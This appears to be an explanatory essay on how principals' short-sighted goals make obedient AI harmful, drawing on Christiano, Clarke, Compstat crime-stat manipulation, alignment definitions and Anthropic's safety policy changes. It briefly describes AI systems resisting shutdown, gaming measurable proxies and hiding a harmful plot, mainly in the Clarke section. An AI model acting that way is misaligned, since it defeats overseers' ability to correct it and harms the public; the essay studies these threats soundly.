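# AI failures caused by human short-termism: how to divide the work between alignment research and governance

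## How people's choice of goals can turn AI to harm

AI alignment research is technical work on getting AI systems to have the aims people intend, and on checking that they do. It usually concerns systems that learned to pursue something other than what their designers wanted. But an AI system can also do harm while working just as ordered. A company may want higher sales this quarter and care little what its customers will think of it in five years. A mayor may want good figures before an election. A system that follows their orders will deliver the sales and the figures, probably faster than their staff could, and the harm will still follow later.

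People who work on AI disagree about who should deal with the harm that comes from giving AI short-sighted goals. Alignment researchers could treat it as part of their own problem or leave it to the economists, lawyers and policymakers who already study short-sighted companies and governments.

The principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf an AI system, the agent, acts. It may be a user, a company that deploys the system, its developer, or a state. The harm discussed here comes from what the principal asks for, and can occur even if the agent is perfectly loyal. In economics, the principal-agent problem is instead the risk that an agent, such as a company's manager, will put his own interests before the shareholders'. Short-termism means giving later consequences less weight than the principal, or the people affected, would give them on reflection. A shopkeeper who sells stock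 at a loss to pay this month's rent is not short-termist if she would do it again after thinking it over. Governance covers the laws, institutions, contracts, incentives and norms that shape what principals do with AI, and the study of them.

A proxy is a measurable stand-in for what someone really wants. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth gives everyday examples, such as measuring test scores when we care about education, or counting steps when we care about health. Neth also works through a small case based on a model by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell. Suppose someone cares equally about two things, x and y, and wants x + y to be as large as possible. Resources are limited, so 2^x + 2^y cannot exceed 20, and neither quantity can fall below zero. The best total is about 6.64, with about 3.32 of each. If she can measure only x and increases it as far as possible, y drops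 to zero and the total ends at about 4.25. She ends up worse off if she began with 3 of each, but slightly better off if she began with 2 of each. Pursuing a proxy can therefore help for a while, and whether it does harm in the end depends on the starting point and on how far the neglected thing can fall.

### Christiano's story of 2019

In 2019 Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, published the essay *What failure looks like*. He thought the usual picture of AI catastrophe, in which a malicious machine surprises its makers and quickly overpowers everyone, was probably wrong, and he tried to describe a more realistic one. The first part, "You get what you measure", is about the goals that people give to AI systems.

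Christiano distinguishes goals that can be pursued by trial and error from goals that cannot. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many ways of persuading him and keep those that work, because the result shows quickly. Someone who wants to help Bob work out whether he should vote for Alice cannot do this, because nothing that happens within a week would reveal whether the vote helped bring about the kind of society Bob wants. The helper has to understand the issue instead. Reducing reported crime and preventing crime differ in the same way.

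Christiano argues that machine learning widens the gap between easy-to-measure and hard-to-measure goals. It mostly works by trying many things and doing more of what works, and a computer can make far more attempts than a person can. This helps most when people can measure the results. One reader objected that organisations already chase what they can count, and that a generally intelligent system ought to be able to pursue unmeasurable goals too. Christiano granted that nothing about AI inherently rules this out, but he was describing what he thought most likely to go wrong with the methods people actually use. His argument therefore fails if AI systems become about as good at hard-to-measure goals as at easy-to-measure ones before people have handed them much of the economy.

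In Christiano's scenario, people want to use AI's power, so they build proxies for what they care about and set AI systems to pursue them in companies, police forces and legislatures. This goes well at first, but the proxies later diverge from the real aims. Companies that maximise profit, for example, come to make much of it by manipulating customers and capturing regulators. For a time people notice such problems and fix them by improving the measure or forbidding a particular abuse. As the systems grow more complicated, the fixes become too hard for people to work out unaided, so they hand those over to trial and error as well, with another measurable target. A state that sharply slows its use of AI falls behind economically and militarily. Meanwhile most people really are getting richer, and well-informed observers disagree in good faith about whether anything is wrong. Christiano doubts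 that there will be a moment when everybody recognises the failure. People gradually lose their ability to steer society, which he called "going out with a whimper".

In the discussion under the essay, Christiano explained what kind of failure he meant. A reader had listed further dangers, among them AI propaganda so effective that it would drive people more or less insane. Christiano classed several of these as "different problems not related to intent alignment per se". (Intent alignment means, roughly, that a system is trying to do what its principal wants.) He wrote that he wanted to clarify what happens if people fail to solve intent alignment, and that solving it might give them AI systems that could help with the other problems. The reader objected that propaganda looked like an extreme case of what Christiano had described, machine learning that makes people better at getting what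 they can measure.

In Christiano's story, the police system drives down reported crime because nobody knows how to build one that pursues safety. The failure is technical, even though people chose reported crime as the proxy for safety.

### How the situation could become permanent

Christiano said less about why people could not simply change course later. Sam Clarke's *Clarifying “What failure looks like”* (2020) proposed five mechanisms that could make the situation permanent.

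Clarke begins with short-term incentives and the difficulty of collective action. Companies want quick profits and politicians want to be re-elected soon. Some may know that a proxy will fail in the long run, but anyone who holds back alone falls behind rivals who don't, and loses the influence to change anything. Clarke's example is a police chief whose department uses software to predict crime. The chief may come to realise that the software is biased against people of colour, but keeps it because replacing it with more staff would strain the budget and might let the recorded crime rate rise, which would hurt the chief's career. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, questioned the example in the comments. He argued that someone with full power to decide and a long-term view might still prefer less crime at lower cost with a biased algorithm to more crime with only human bias. Clarke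 conceded this. The exchange is a useful caution against calling a decision short-sighted merely because one dislikes it.

The next two mechanisms, regulatory capture and ambiguity, also concern people. Those who profit from the systems will lobby against limits on them. Clarke points to the $17 million that Facebook spent on lobbying in Washington in 2019, when regulators were trying to rein it in. It will also be unclear how well things are going, because the systems push up the numbers people use to judge that. Defenders of the systems will have statistics to cite, while critics will have little more than a feeling that the world is worse than it could be.

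The next mechanism is dependency. Once AI systems do most of the work of doctors, lawyers and managers, societies will close the schools that trained people for these jobs, and giving the systems up would be like giving up electricity. Clarke's last mechanism is opposition from the systems themselves. A capable system has reason to resist being switched off because it would then miss its target. It might, for instance, divide its opponents' attention or cut the funds for research into better systems. A system with a narrow task and a deadline would do less to resist. Clarke imagines an AI police service whose goal is to have few complaints by the end of the day, and which gives better protection to people who do not complain.

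According to Clarke, incentives, lobbying and ambiguity explain why people let the problem grow, while dependency and opposition explain why they can no longer undo it. Shah agrees with Clarke's weighting of these mechanisms, and his expectation of a permanent failure rests mostly on dependency and opposition. But only opposition requires an AI system at odds with the people it serves. The other mechanisms could all operate in a society whose AI systems obey their owners exactly, since people can come to depend on an obedient system as easily as on a disobedient one.

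None of Clarke's precedents involves AI. Electricity companies went on burning fossil fuels because any one that stopped would have lost out to the rest. Farming may have made human life worse for thousands of years, but farming communities outnumbered foragers and displaced them. In New Zealand, each Māori tribe had good reason to sell land for guns, since tribes without guns suffered terribly in the Musket Wars, but the tribes collectively lost by it. In 1848 alone, by Clarke's figures, British buyers acquired more than 30 per cent of the country for about 225,000 New Zealand dollars in today's money. Clarke calls this evidence far from decisive. It also covers only cases in which the mechanisms took effect, and Clarke leaves the search for cases in which they did not to later research.

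Like Christiano, Clarke assumes that nobody has solved intent alignment. In a footnote, Clarke raises the worry that the same story could happen even with a satisfactory solution, but leaves it for another time and gives no argument for it there. Short-term incentives are one reason it could happen. A police chief who needs a lower crime figure before the next budget may knowingly want the figure rather than less crime. An AI system that understood the chief perfectly and tried to do what the chief wanted would then pursue the figure.

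### The same failure without AI

Clarke also discusses a case of this kind from ordinary police work. In 1994 the New York City Police Department introduced Compstat, a management system in which senior officers map crime, review the numbers at regular meetings and hold local commanders to account for them. The most important numbers are for index crime, the serious offences such as robbery and burglary that make up the headline rate. The department has publicised a fall of almost 80 per cent in index crime since 1990, and police forces across the United States have copied the system.

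*Police Manipulations of Crime Reporting* (Eterno, Verma and Silverman, 2014) gives the fullest evidence of how the pressure affected the figures. It analyses 1,770 of the replies to an anonymous questionnaire sent to 4,069 retired New York officers in March 2012. Respondents reported whether they had personal knowledge of anyone changing crime reports to make the figures look better. The share who said yes was 30.3 per cent among those who retired before Compstat, 34.5 per cent among those who retired between 1994 and 2001, and 55.5 per cent among those who retired from 2002 on. One respondent described how a robbery was recorded as a larceny and an assault, two misdemeanours in place of a felony. Others described thefts recorded as lost property.

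These answers are limited evidence, because an officer's knowledge could be second-hand and the sample came from a register that retirees join voluntarily. Manipulation was also plainly not new in 1994. Reported manipulation rose only slightly when Compstat arrived, and the large rise came under a later mayor and commissioner. The officers also rated the pressure they had felt from management on a scale from 1 to 10. Pressure to downgrade index crimes averaged 3.77 before Compstat, 4.16 in its early years and 5.63 after 2001. Pressure to report accurately rose at first, from 5.25 to 5.75, and then fell back to 5.28. The proxy was the same throughout the Compstat years, but it seems to have done more damage once managers pushed harder for low numbers and less hard for accurate ones.

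It is less clear how much the manipulation distorted the totals. A committee of former federal prosecutors, appointed by the police commissioner, reviewed the department's audits, and DNAinfo's *NYPD Audit Finds Thousands of Crimes Were Downgraded* (2013) reports its estimates. The city should have recorded about 619 more felony assaults in 2009, beyond the more than 16,000 it did record. With corrected figures, grand larceny fell by 2.9 per cent between 2009 and 2010 rather than 3.6 per cent. Eterno and his co-authors object that the committee examined the auditing system and not the written complaints. NYU Marron Institute's *Is the NYPD Juking Its Stats?* compares the retired officers' answers with the criminologist Franklin Zimring's research on the city's long decline in crime, which seems hard to reconcile with systematic manipulation. The department's defenders in City Journal dismiss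 an earlier survey of captains by Eterno and Silverman as flawed, and insist that the department takes the integrity of its data seriously. Clarke thinks it plausible that the pressure left cities less safe than they would have been without Compstat, but the evidence supports only the smaller claim that officers under pressure distorted the count while crime was probably falling anyway.

Washington's police adopted parts of Compstat from 2002 and have since faced similar accusations. The House Oversight Committee (2025) published testimony that, in its view, showed police leaders making the suppression of crime figures their top priority. Within days, the committee's Democratic staff published a report defending the claim that crime had fallen. The D.C. Office of the Inspector General's *The Metropolitan Police Department’s Crime Data Reporting Processes and Data Reliability Controls* (2026)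 reports that the department disbanded its independent review unit around 2013 and never replaced it, and that the records system let authorised users change the offence on an approved report without alerting the officer who wrote it. The inspectors did not test whether past figures were false, but they cite research on forces where the people who record crime are also judged by the figures, which finds an "inherent incentive to influence the numbers".

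If such a department used an AI system to classify reports, the system might mark robberies as larcenies because its training happened to reward low totals, even though the commanders wanted the truth. Finding and fixing that fault is a job for alignment researchers. But if the commanders wanted low totals, better alignment would make the system produce false figures more reliably. Clarke suspected that tampering would also be harder to catch, since people could eventually see what was going on inside Compstat, while machine-learning systems are hard to interpret. Shah replied that such systems are easier to inspect than people, at least where one system replaces one person. If he is right, alignment researchers could help even when the commanders are dishonest, by providing a way to see what the system is doing, though someone outside the department would still need the authority to look.

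## What intent alignment covers and what it leaves out

If an AI system falsifies crime figures because its commanders want it to, whether that is an alignment failure depends on the definition of alignment, and researchers use several. The narrowest common one comes from Christiano, who wrote in April 2018 that an AI system A is aligned with an operator H, its principal, when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do". Under this definition, the alignment problem is how to build powerful AI systems that are aligned with their operators. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano gave the same definition under the name "intent alignment", which other researchers have since adopted.

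The definition concerns what the system is trying to do, whether or not it succeeds. Christiano compares such a system to a human assistant who tries her hardest to do what her employer wants. He would call her aligned even if she misunderstood an instruction, failed to foresee a side effect, or did not realise that her employer would mind it. Learning more about the world or her employer would make her a better assistant but no more aligned. He also allows that an aligned system might build an unaligned one by accident.

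The phrase "what H wants" has two readings, which philosophers call de dicto and de re. Suppose a system buys apples because it believes its operator likes them, but the operator really prefers oranges. On the de re reading, "what the operator wants" means oranges, and the system is not trying to get those. On the de dicto reading, the system is trying to get whatever the operator wants, but is wrong about what that is. Christiano intends the de dicto reading, so this system is aligned. An aligned system would also try to find out what its operator wants. It would decide whether to ask by weighing how much the choice matters, how sure it is of its guess and how annoying a question would be.

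A critic of Christiano's definition of alignment, "trying to do what H wants", saw no clear line between being mistaken about what someone wants and pursuing something unrelated. The critic's example was inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers a person's goals from their behaviour. If the method rests on poor assumptions about human behaviour, the system will infer the wrong goals and pursue those. The critic concluded that the definition depends on how an observer chooses to interpret an algorithm. Christiano admits that his definition is "extremely imprecise", but he thinks some cases are clear. A system that overlooks a moral problem its operator would have cared about is aligned but mistaken. A system that secretly plots to kill everyone is not aligned, because it hides the plot knowing that nobody wants it. Christiano considers "what H wants" a more troublesome term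 than "trying", though both are vague, and it is the one that matters for short-sighted principals.

### Why Christiano drew the line there

Christiano thought a broader definition would also be defensible, but he liked it less because it would include many problems he considered much less urgent. He also thought those problems would probably need completely different techniques.

Christiano had previously written about the "AI control problem", following the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In 2017 Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risks of advanced AI, suggested "alignment" to him as a replacement. Bostrom distinguishes two principal-agent problems, one among people, such as a project's sponsors and its engineers, and one between people and the AI system they build. By Christiano's account, Bensinger proposed the word for the problem between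 people and the system, so it did not cover what the sponsors want or whether that is wise.

Rohin Shah restated the case for urgency by dividing the work into motivation and competence. Researchers first have to build a system that is trying to do what people want, and then make it good enough to succeed. A well-motivated system may still blunder, but Shah thought it much less likely to cause something like human extinction. He also expected that it would easily see that it ought to help people understand their own values and avoid drastic and irreversible actions in the meantime. If he is right, much of the remaining work can wait until well-motivated systems can help with it. Wei Dai agreed that the system would see that it ought to help, but thought that actually helping would be much harder. He also asked how the system could tell which actions are drastic before it knows what people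 value.

In one exchange, Christiano listed several ways an AI system might let its owner down. While fighting for the owner's values, it might accept a risk of extinction that the owner would reject on reflection. It might also give in to someone who credibly threatened to blow up the world. He didn't consider these alignment problems, because people will face them "whether or not we build an AI", and because the methods for solving them probably have little to do with those for building an AI that won't kill us outright. The first reason also applies to short-termism, since companies and police departments suffered from it long before they had AI.

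Christiano later retracted the sentence giving his two reasons, writing that it was bad to use a definition to imply that some research deserves higher or lower priority. He still wanted to discuss alignment and try to solve it separately from the other problems, but he did not think it obvious that alignment should come first. So the definition marks out a kind of problem, and anyone who cites it to show that principals' aims matter less is claiming more than Christiano does.

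### A manager who wants better figures this quarter

A sales manager tells an AI system to raise this quarter's figures. Taken literally, the instruction allows anything that raises the number, including recording orders that no customer has placed. She probably means more real sales before the end of the quarter, which the system could achieve with steep discounts. But customers would then buy early what they would have bought anyway and learn to wait for the next sale, so the following year goes badly. If she had thought about it for an hour, she might have wanted smaller discounts and a better year.

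An intent-aligned system would not record fake orders, because it would be trying to do what the manager wants, and she wants sales. If she did want fake orders, it would try to supply them, as in the police case. Such a system serves the intention behind her words, but it is less clear whether it also serves what she would want after an hour's thought. One participant in these discussions pointed out that "intent alignment" covers only a system that intends to do what a person wants it to do. He thought it important to also have a name for a system that intends to pursue the person's true goals.

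Christiano meant his definition to take more account of the manager's second thoughts than its wording suggests. He told Dai that he used "want" for an idealisation that is hard to define, and did not mean it narrowly. In ordinary English, he argued, a helper has made a mistake if he tries to get us what we want but fails to mention something that would have completely changed our minds. On this reading, the system ought to tell the manager what discounts will do to next year's sales. If it never thinks of next year, it has made a mistake but is still aligned. If it foresees the bad year, knows that she would care, and keeps quiet so that it can finish the task, it is hard to describe it as trying to do what she wants. Dai doubted that readers would understand all this from "want", which usually refers to what people currently think they want, and urged Christiano to add an adjective.

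In a later discussion, another participant offered a further defense of intent alignment. Someone who starts with a system that follows only her surface commands will soon want it to have common sense and do what she means. As long as she also wants it to understand and follow her wishes about her own wishes, it can progress from there. For example, a manager who knows she tends to panic in the last weeks of a quarter could tell the system in January to warn her and to hold back any discount until she has slept on it. A system that was trying to do what she wanted would do so, even if nobody had built a theory of her true interests into it.

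This is a good reply where people are unhappy with their own short-sightedness, but it fails where the manager doesn't want to look further ahead. Suppose her bonus depends on the quarter, she expects to work elsewhere by spring, and after reflection she still wants the figures. Her choice harms the company and whoever inherits her job, but an assistant loyal to her has no reason to hesitate. Dai was concerned about people who do not care much how their values develop and so would never ask for help with them. He thought it would be easier to persuade a few AI designers to build systems that help anyway than to persuade all users to want help. Christiano agreed that it was reasonable to try to influence how people's values change when they care little about those changes, though he warned that some of this amounts to a contest over whose influence wins.

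### Dai's objection and the broad definition

Dai liked Shah's division into motivation and competence as a way of breaking up a large problem, but objected that it moved some problems he considered crucial out of alignment, implying that they matter less. Those problems included helping people understand their values better and defending those values against manipulation by other AI systems. He wrote that using the narrow definition made him feel that he was accepting Christiano's priorities, even when everyone knew which definition was in use.

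Dai also expected the two senses of "alignment" to cause practical confusion, which he thought could lead to serious policy errors. Saying that AI alignment is the most urgent problem to work on is a much larger claim if alignment means everything that makes AI turn out well than if it means getting systems to try to do what their operators want. A listener who knows the broad sense may hear that a researcher is optimistic about his approach to alignment and conclude that the whole problem is easier than anyone meant to suggest.

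Dai kept returning to a problem close to short-termism. He feared that AI systems could corrupt people's values without meaning any harm. They might give people so much power so quickly that their moral development could not keep up. They might offer pleasures that parts of the mind cannot resist, such as more powerful versions of video games and social media. They might also, at a user's request, produce moral arguments that were wrong but extremely persuasive. In such cases the system is trying to do what its principal wants, and in doing so it changes what the principal wants. If the manager's system keeps showing her how good this quarter could look, she may come to care less about next year.

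The broad definition that Dai preferred appeared on Arbital, a reference website to which MIRI's researchers contributed. It defined alignment as the whole research topic of how to develop sufficiently advanced machine intelligences so that running them produces good outcomes in the real world. Christiano thought this definition was extremely bad. Advances in fundamental physics might stop a powerful AI from setting off a catastrophe in a high-energy experiment, so physics would count as alignment research. Nearly all other research on catastrophic risk would count for similar reasons. So would work on AI ethics, on the fair distribution of AI's benefits, and even on making AI more capable, provided it improved the outcome, as almost everyone who works on AI believes their work does. Christiano preferred the older phrase "beneficial AI" for the broad topic.

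Dai would have included problems that AI makes much worse, and problems that AI did not cause but that some feature of AI design might best solve, because AI researchers are responsible for them or could help solve them. He would have excluded problems that AI does not make worse and that AI design probably cannot help with. This rule is more useful here than either definition because it depends on facts that people can investigate. Short-termism would count if Christiano was right in 2019 that machine learning makes easily measured goals much easier to pursue than other goals. It would also count if designers could do something about it, for example by building systems that reliably warn people like the sales manager.

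Bensinger defined the problem differently, as finding a way to use very capable systems for at least some ambitious purposes without inadvertently causing anything terrible, judged by the operator's explicit and implicit preferences. Implicit preferences include things the manager cares about but never thought to mention. Bensinger accepted a system that follows the letter of an order only where the gap between letter and spirit would not be catastrophic. He deliberately set aside disagreements about values and coordination problems between people. Under his definition, a bad year for one company would be too small to count, and a ruinous race between many companies would largely be a coordination problem.

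Neither side persuaded the other about how to use the word "alignment". Dai believed MIRI had used the broad sense first. Christiano pointed to a 2014 paper in which MIRI called a system aligned if it "reliably pursues beneficial goals", which he took to mean much the same as his own definition. One member of the institute later described a "messy patchwork of different definitions" and said he had basically given up on uniformity. It would be odd to use this history to decide who works on short-sighted principals. The broad definition would make their aims part of alignment without giving alignment researchers any new way to change them.

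### Direct and social alignment

The manager who is leaving in the spring harms other people, and economists have better terms for that than Christiano and Dai were using. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, distinguish direct alignment from social alignment. A system is directly aligned if it pursues goals consistent with its operator's, regardless of how it affects others. It is socially aligned if it pursues goals consistent with society's, taking into account the welfare of everyone it affects. The difference lies in externalities, the costs and benefits of a choice that fall on people who did not agree to it.

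Korinek and Balwit illustrate the difference between direct and social alignment with Mark, who develops a recommendation system to maximise the time users spend on a social network. It works, but it also increases political polarisation. In one version of the story, Mark is dismayed because he had set too narrow a goal and got an effect he did not want. Korinek and Balwit count this as a failure of direct alignment. In the other version, he learns of the polarisation and does not change course. The system has then done what he wanted, and the failure is one of social alignment. The software and its effects are the same in both versions, so nobody could tell which failure had occurred without knowing what Mark wanted.

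Korinek and Balwit say direct alignment requires three steps. The principal must work out what her goals are, convey them to the system, and have the system turn them into the right actions. The first step includes choosing a goal that does not damage other things she values, so they would count a manager who spoils her own next year by asking for too much this quarter as a problem of direct alignment. They read Christiano's definition as largely concerned with direct alignment, since his operator may want something that does great harm to others. His definition is narrower still, because a system can meet it by trying to do exactly what the principal wants, even if she has misjudged her own goals.

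Korinek and Balwit's social alignment requires a system to balance costs and benefits the way society would choose. The system may still harm some people. One that displaces some jobs may be worth having if it creates enough value, and competition between companies hurts the losers in ways that most societies accept. As an ideal benchmark, Korinek and Balwit imagine a society that has a complete ranking of all the options and runs the AI system itself. Social alignment would then be the same as direct alignment, with society as the operator.

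Real societies have no such ranking. If three people vote on options A, B and C in pairs, majorities may prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. The economist Kenneth Arrow showed around 1950 that no general method of combining people's rankings avoids this kind of problem, except letting one person dictate the result. Korinek and Balwit therefore settle for a partial ranking. People broadly agree that saving lives is good and that active discrimination against minorities is bad, and a system is socially aligned if it never chooses against such agreement. Where people disagree, governance must settle on norms. It must also enforce existing norms on the people who build and run AI systems, and create new ones for harms that older rules do not cover.

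This approach puts the departing manager, who leaves others to pay for her bonus, on the governance side. It gives less guidance on a short-sighted public. The definition of social alignment covers everyone a system affects, which could include people not yet born, but the ranking comes from what members of society agree on. If voters care little about the 2050s, a system that follows their preferences will also give that decade little weight.

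Others reject a division of labour that leaves the goals of institutions out of alignment research. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) starts from the same observation, that a system perfectly aligned with the organisation that runs it can still do harm when the organisation's goals conflict with other people's. It proposes aligning AI systems and the institutions that shape them at the same time. On the technical side, present methods represent what people value as utility functions, lists of preferences or plain text. The proposed "thick models of value" would have enough structure to distinguish enduring values from fleeting preferences. A system with such a model might distinguish the manager's wish for a good quarter from her wish to run a good business. So far, the argument shows only that this would be desirable. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) is more sceptical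 about technical solutions. It argues that individually aligned systems can still be harmful collectively, and that alignment research should add to political and institutional measures without replacing them.

Intent-aligned systems can also be dangerous when their users mean harm. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. They think techniques without this drawback are possible in principle, but that good governance is essential in any case.

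### How developers draw the line

Companies that build AI systems have to decide which of these problems to work on, and two of them have published detailed accounts. Google DeepMind's account, which has the same Rohin Shah as its lead author, keeps close to the narrow conception. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, consider artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean, roughly, a system at least as good as the top 1 per cent of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks. They confine themselves to harms large enough to significantly damage humanity, and sort the ways in which such harms could come about into four areas:

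| Area | What happens | What mainly drives it |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A user tells the system to cause harm, against the developer's intent | A hostile user |
| Misalignment | The system knowingly causes harm, against the developer's intent | A hostile AI system |
| Mistakes | The system causes harm without realising it | A complicated world |
| Structural risks | Several people, organisations or systems interact harmfully, and no single one is at fault | Incentives and culture |

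The technical programme covers misuse and misalignment. Shah and his co-authors leave out mistakes because ordinary safety engineering should make very large ones unlikely. They leave out structural risks, a much bigger category, for two reasons. Each one often needs its own solution, and an AI developer can do little about them alone because they often call for new norms or institutions. This is close to Christiano's argument about techniques, but they don't make his argument about urgency. They call governance "equally if not more important" than the technical work they describe, and they expect some of that work to help with structural risks. If developers learn to align models to any target they choose, regulators could require models to meet loosely worded standards that nobody could write as exact rules.

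The sales manager does not fit easily into any of the four areas. She is not telling the system to cause harm, so this is not misuse. If the system does not predict the bad year, it has made a mistake. If it does predict it, the classification depends on what the developer wanted, because DeepMind defines misalignment by the developer's intent, where Christiano defined it by the operator's. A system that served the manager faithfully could count as misaligned if the developer did not want its product to do such things. Her case is not structural either, because a change in one person's behaviour would have prevented the harm. It becomes structural when every company in the industry is under the same pressure and a manager who holds back loses her job to one who does not. Shah and his co-authors say that their areas are not exhaustive, and one company's bad year is far below the scale of harm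 they consider. But they also leave to others the harm that Clarke described, in which no company can afford to stop alone.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, defines its own task more broadly. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), published on 21 January 2026, describes the values and behaviour the company wants from its general-purpose models and plays a central part in their training. It is a statement of aims, and Anthropic concedes that Claude's behaviour may not always live up to it.

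The constitution asks Claude to attend to a person's immediate desires, the final goals behind the request, and the standards the person takes for granted. These correspond roughly to the manager's instruction and the intention behind it. The constitution also asks Claude to consider users' wellbeing, with proper weight on their "long-term flourishing" as well as their immediate interests. Anthropic observes that it is easy to build technology that serves people's short-term interests but harms them in the long term, such as media designed to hold attention, and does not want Claude to be like that. Claude may let people rely on it in ways that they "would endorse on reflection". Relying on Claude for a piece of code is fine for someone who has no wish to learn to write it, but may not be for someone who has said she wants to improve her own skills.

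This goes beyond the surface reading of Christiano's definition and comes close to the idealised "want" that he explained to Dai. Anthropic also sets limits to it. Claude should not be paternalistic or impose its own idea of what is good for people, and it should respect users' right to decide matters within their own life and purview. If it disagrees with how a user wants a bug fixed, it can say so, but should then try to fix it the user's way. A sales manager who used Claude directly could therefore expect it to comment on the effect on next year's sales and then, most likely, help with the discounts.

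The constitution's provision on wellbeing applies to users, the people who talk to Claude. Anthropic wants Claude to treat instructions from operators, the companies and individuals who build products on Claude, like those of a relatively trusted manager or employer. Claude should generally follow even an unusual instruction if there is plausibly a legitimate business reason for it, but should give operators less benefit of the doubt as the potential harm grows. Claude should also consider operators' final goals, and operators cannot remove certain protections for users. But if a company builds Claude into its sales software and sets it to work on the quarterly figures, Claude will see an ordinary business reason for the work, whether or not the company plans beyond the end of the quarter.

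## When a failure comes from the principal

Suppose such a company loses half its sales the following year because its AI system offered steep discounts in the last weeks of the quarter. One can test whether the system or the company is at fault by imagining a system that does exactly what the company wants. If sales would still have collapsed, the failure is principal-driven. If they would have held up, the system did something its principal did not want, which is the kind of failure alignment researchers usually study.

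By this replacement test, the polarisation in Korinek and Balwit's story is principal-driven only in the version where Mark carries on regardless. The test gives a definite answer only if "wants" means what the principal wants now, knowing what she knows now. If it meant what she would want after long thought, as in Christiano's idealised sense, most short-sightedness would disappear, because the system would never carry out an order that she would have withdrawn. The replacement must also know no more than the system it replaces. Otherwise it might foresee the bad year and warn the company, and sales would then hold up because the system forecast better, not because it was more obedient.

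Nobody can run this test on a real company, but some historical cases approximate it. New York's police distorted their crime figures under Compstat with no AI system involved.

### Why principals ask for the wrong thing

Principals ask for harmful things for at least five reasons, and a remedy for one, such as a bonus paid over five years, may not address the others.

The most familiar reason a failure comes from the principal is impatience. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) describes a party guest who finds that she has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. Her host might conclude that she loves chips and refill the bowl, when she may be hoping he will put it somewhere else. A recommendation system makes the same mistake when it keeps giving users what they choose in the moment and they later regret it.

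A manager rewarded for short-term results may have nothing to regret, like the sales manager who expects to leave before the bad year. A plant manager with an annual bonus might have an AI scheduling system postpone maintenance, and she could move to another job before the machines break down.

Externalities harm outsiders from the start. In a 2023 talk, *Sociotechnical AI safety*, the AI researcher David Krueger gave the extreme example of being able to make a billion dollars from a system that had a one-in-a-million chance of killing everybody. The developer's own risk of dying is one in a million, which people accept for much smaller rewards. Across about eight billion people, the same risk amounts to some 8,000 expected deaths, and the developer pays nothing for them. Krueger said that he would want to refuse, but that if such systems existed we would probably all die very quickly.

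Whether his example passes the replacement test depends on where the danger comes from. If customers might use the system to build a weapon, an obedient system is just as dangerous. If the system itself might turn on people, replacing it with an obedient one would remove the danger. But the developer would still have chosen to release a system that might not obey, and would have kept the money. A failure can therefore require both a disobedient system and a reckless principal.

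Apart from competition, the remaining reason is ignorance. A head teacher might buy an AI tutor and judge it by end-of-unit tests. Scores rise, but nobody tests the pupils two years later to see whether they remember anything. She is patient, no bonus depends on the scores, and she wants to help the pupils she may be harming. One good follow-up study could change her mind, whereas the plant manager could read many studies about worn-out machines and still postpone the maintenance.

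### Competition and Anthropic's safety policy

Competition can penalize waiting even when the people in charge would prefer to wait. Anthropic gave this as its reason for withdrawing a promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the voluntary framework it has had since September 2023 for managing catastrophic risks from its models. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, explain that earlier versions defined capability levels and the safeguards each would require. Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put the safeguards in place in time, but dropped that commitment in the version that took effect on 24 February 2026.

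Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains the change as a response to a collective action problem. The danger to society depends on what all developers do. If one paused while others continued with weak protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for.

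In a post on the same day, Anthropic (2026) listed three practical difficulties. First, its staff often could not tell whether a model had reached a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that it was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they ended. Second, governments had moved slowly and the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, some of the stricter safeguards might be impossible for a single company. Researchers at RAND, a policy institute, had judged the highest level of protection for model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, to be "currently not possible". According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an Anthropic executive told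 TIME that it made no sense to make commitments alone if competitors were "blazing ahead".

This passes the replacement test. Under the old policy, for example, Anthropic committed that once its models became capable enough, its security would be strong enough to stop hostile states from stealing their weights. It now recommends that standard for the whole industry. If a hostile state stole a model, how faithfully the model had served Anthropic would make no difference.

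The company's reasons also suit its own interests, so outside opinion matters. Williams and Freund, who write for the Centre for the Governance of AI, at first disliked the change. They feared that Anthropic would be more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. They came to view it more favourably partly because they had never expected Anthropic to pause. A footnote in the old policy already allowed it to relax its safeguards if a rival was about to reach the same threshold without equivalent ones. The old rule also gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since that could trigger a costly pause. They noted that Anthropic had not lowered any protection already in place. But they argued that if collective action is the real problem, Anthropic should be pressing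 harder for regulation.

Others thought that Anthropic had broken its word. In the discussion under Holden Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), one critic wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy was a binding commitment the company could not later abandon. Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, replied that his own writing on such commitments had generally discussed escape clauses and had always relied on the commitments leading to government policy.

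Anthropic retained some promises to wait. It says it will delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, for as long as it believes its lead is significant. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor that will soon have one has strong safety measures and its own fall short of theirs. Both promises apply only when Anthropic loses little by waiting or when its competitors are being patient too, as one would expect if competition discourages waiting. Anthropic revised the policy four more times between April and July 2026.

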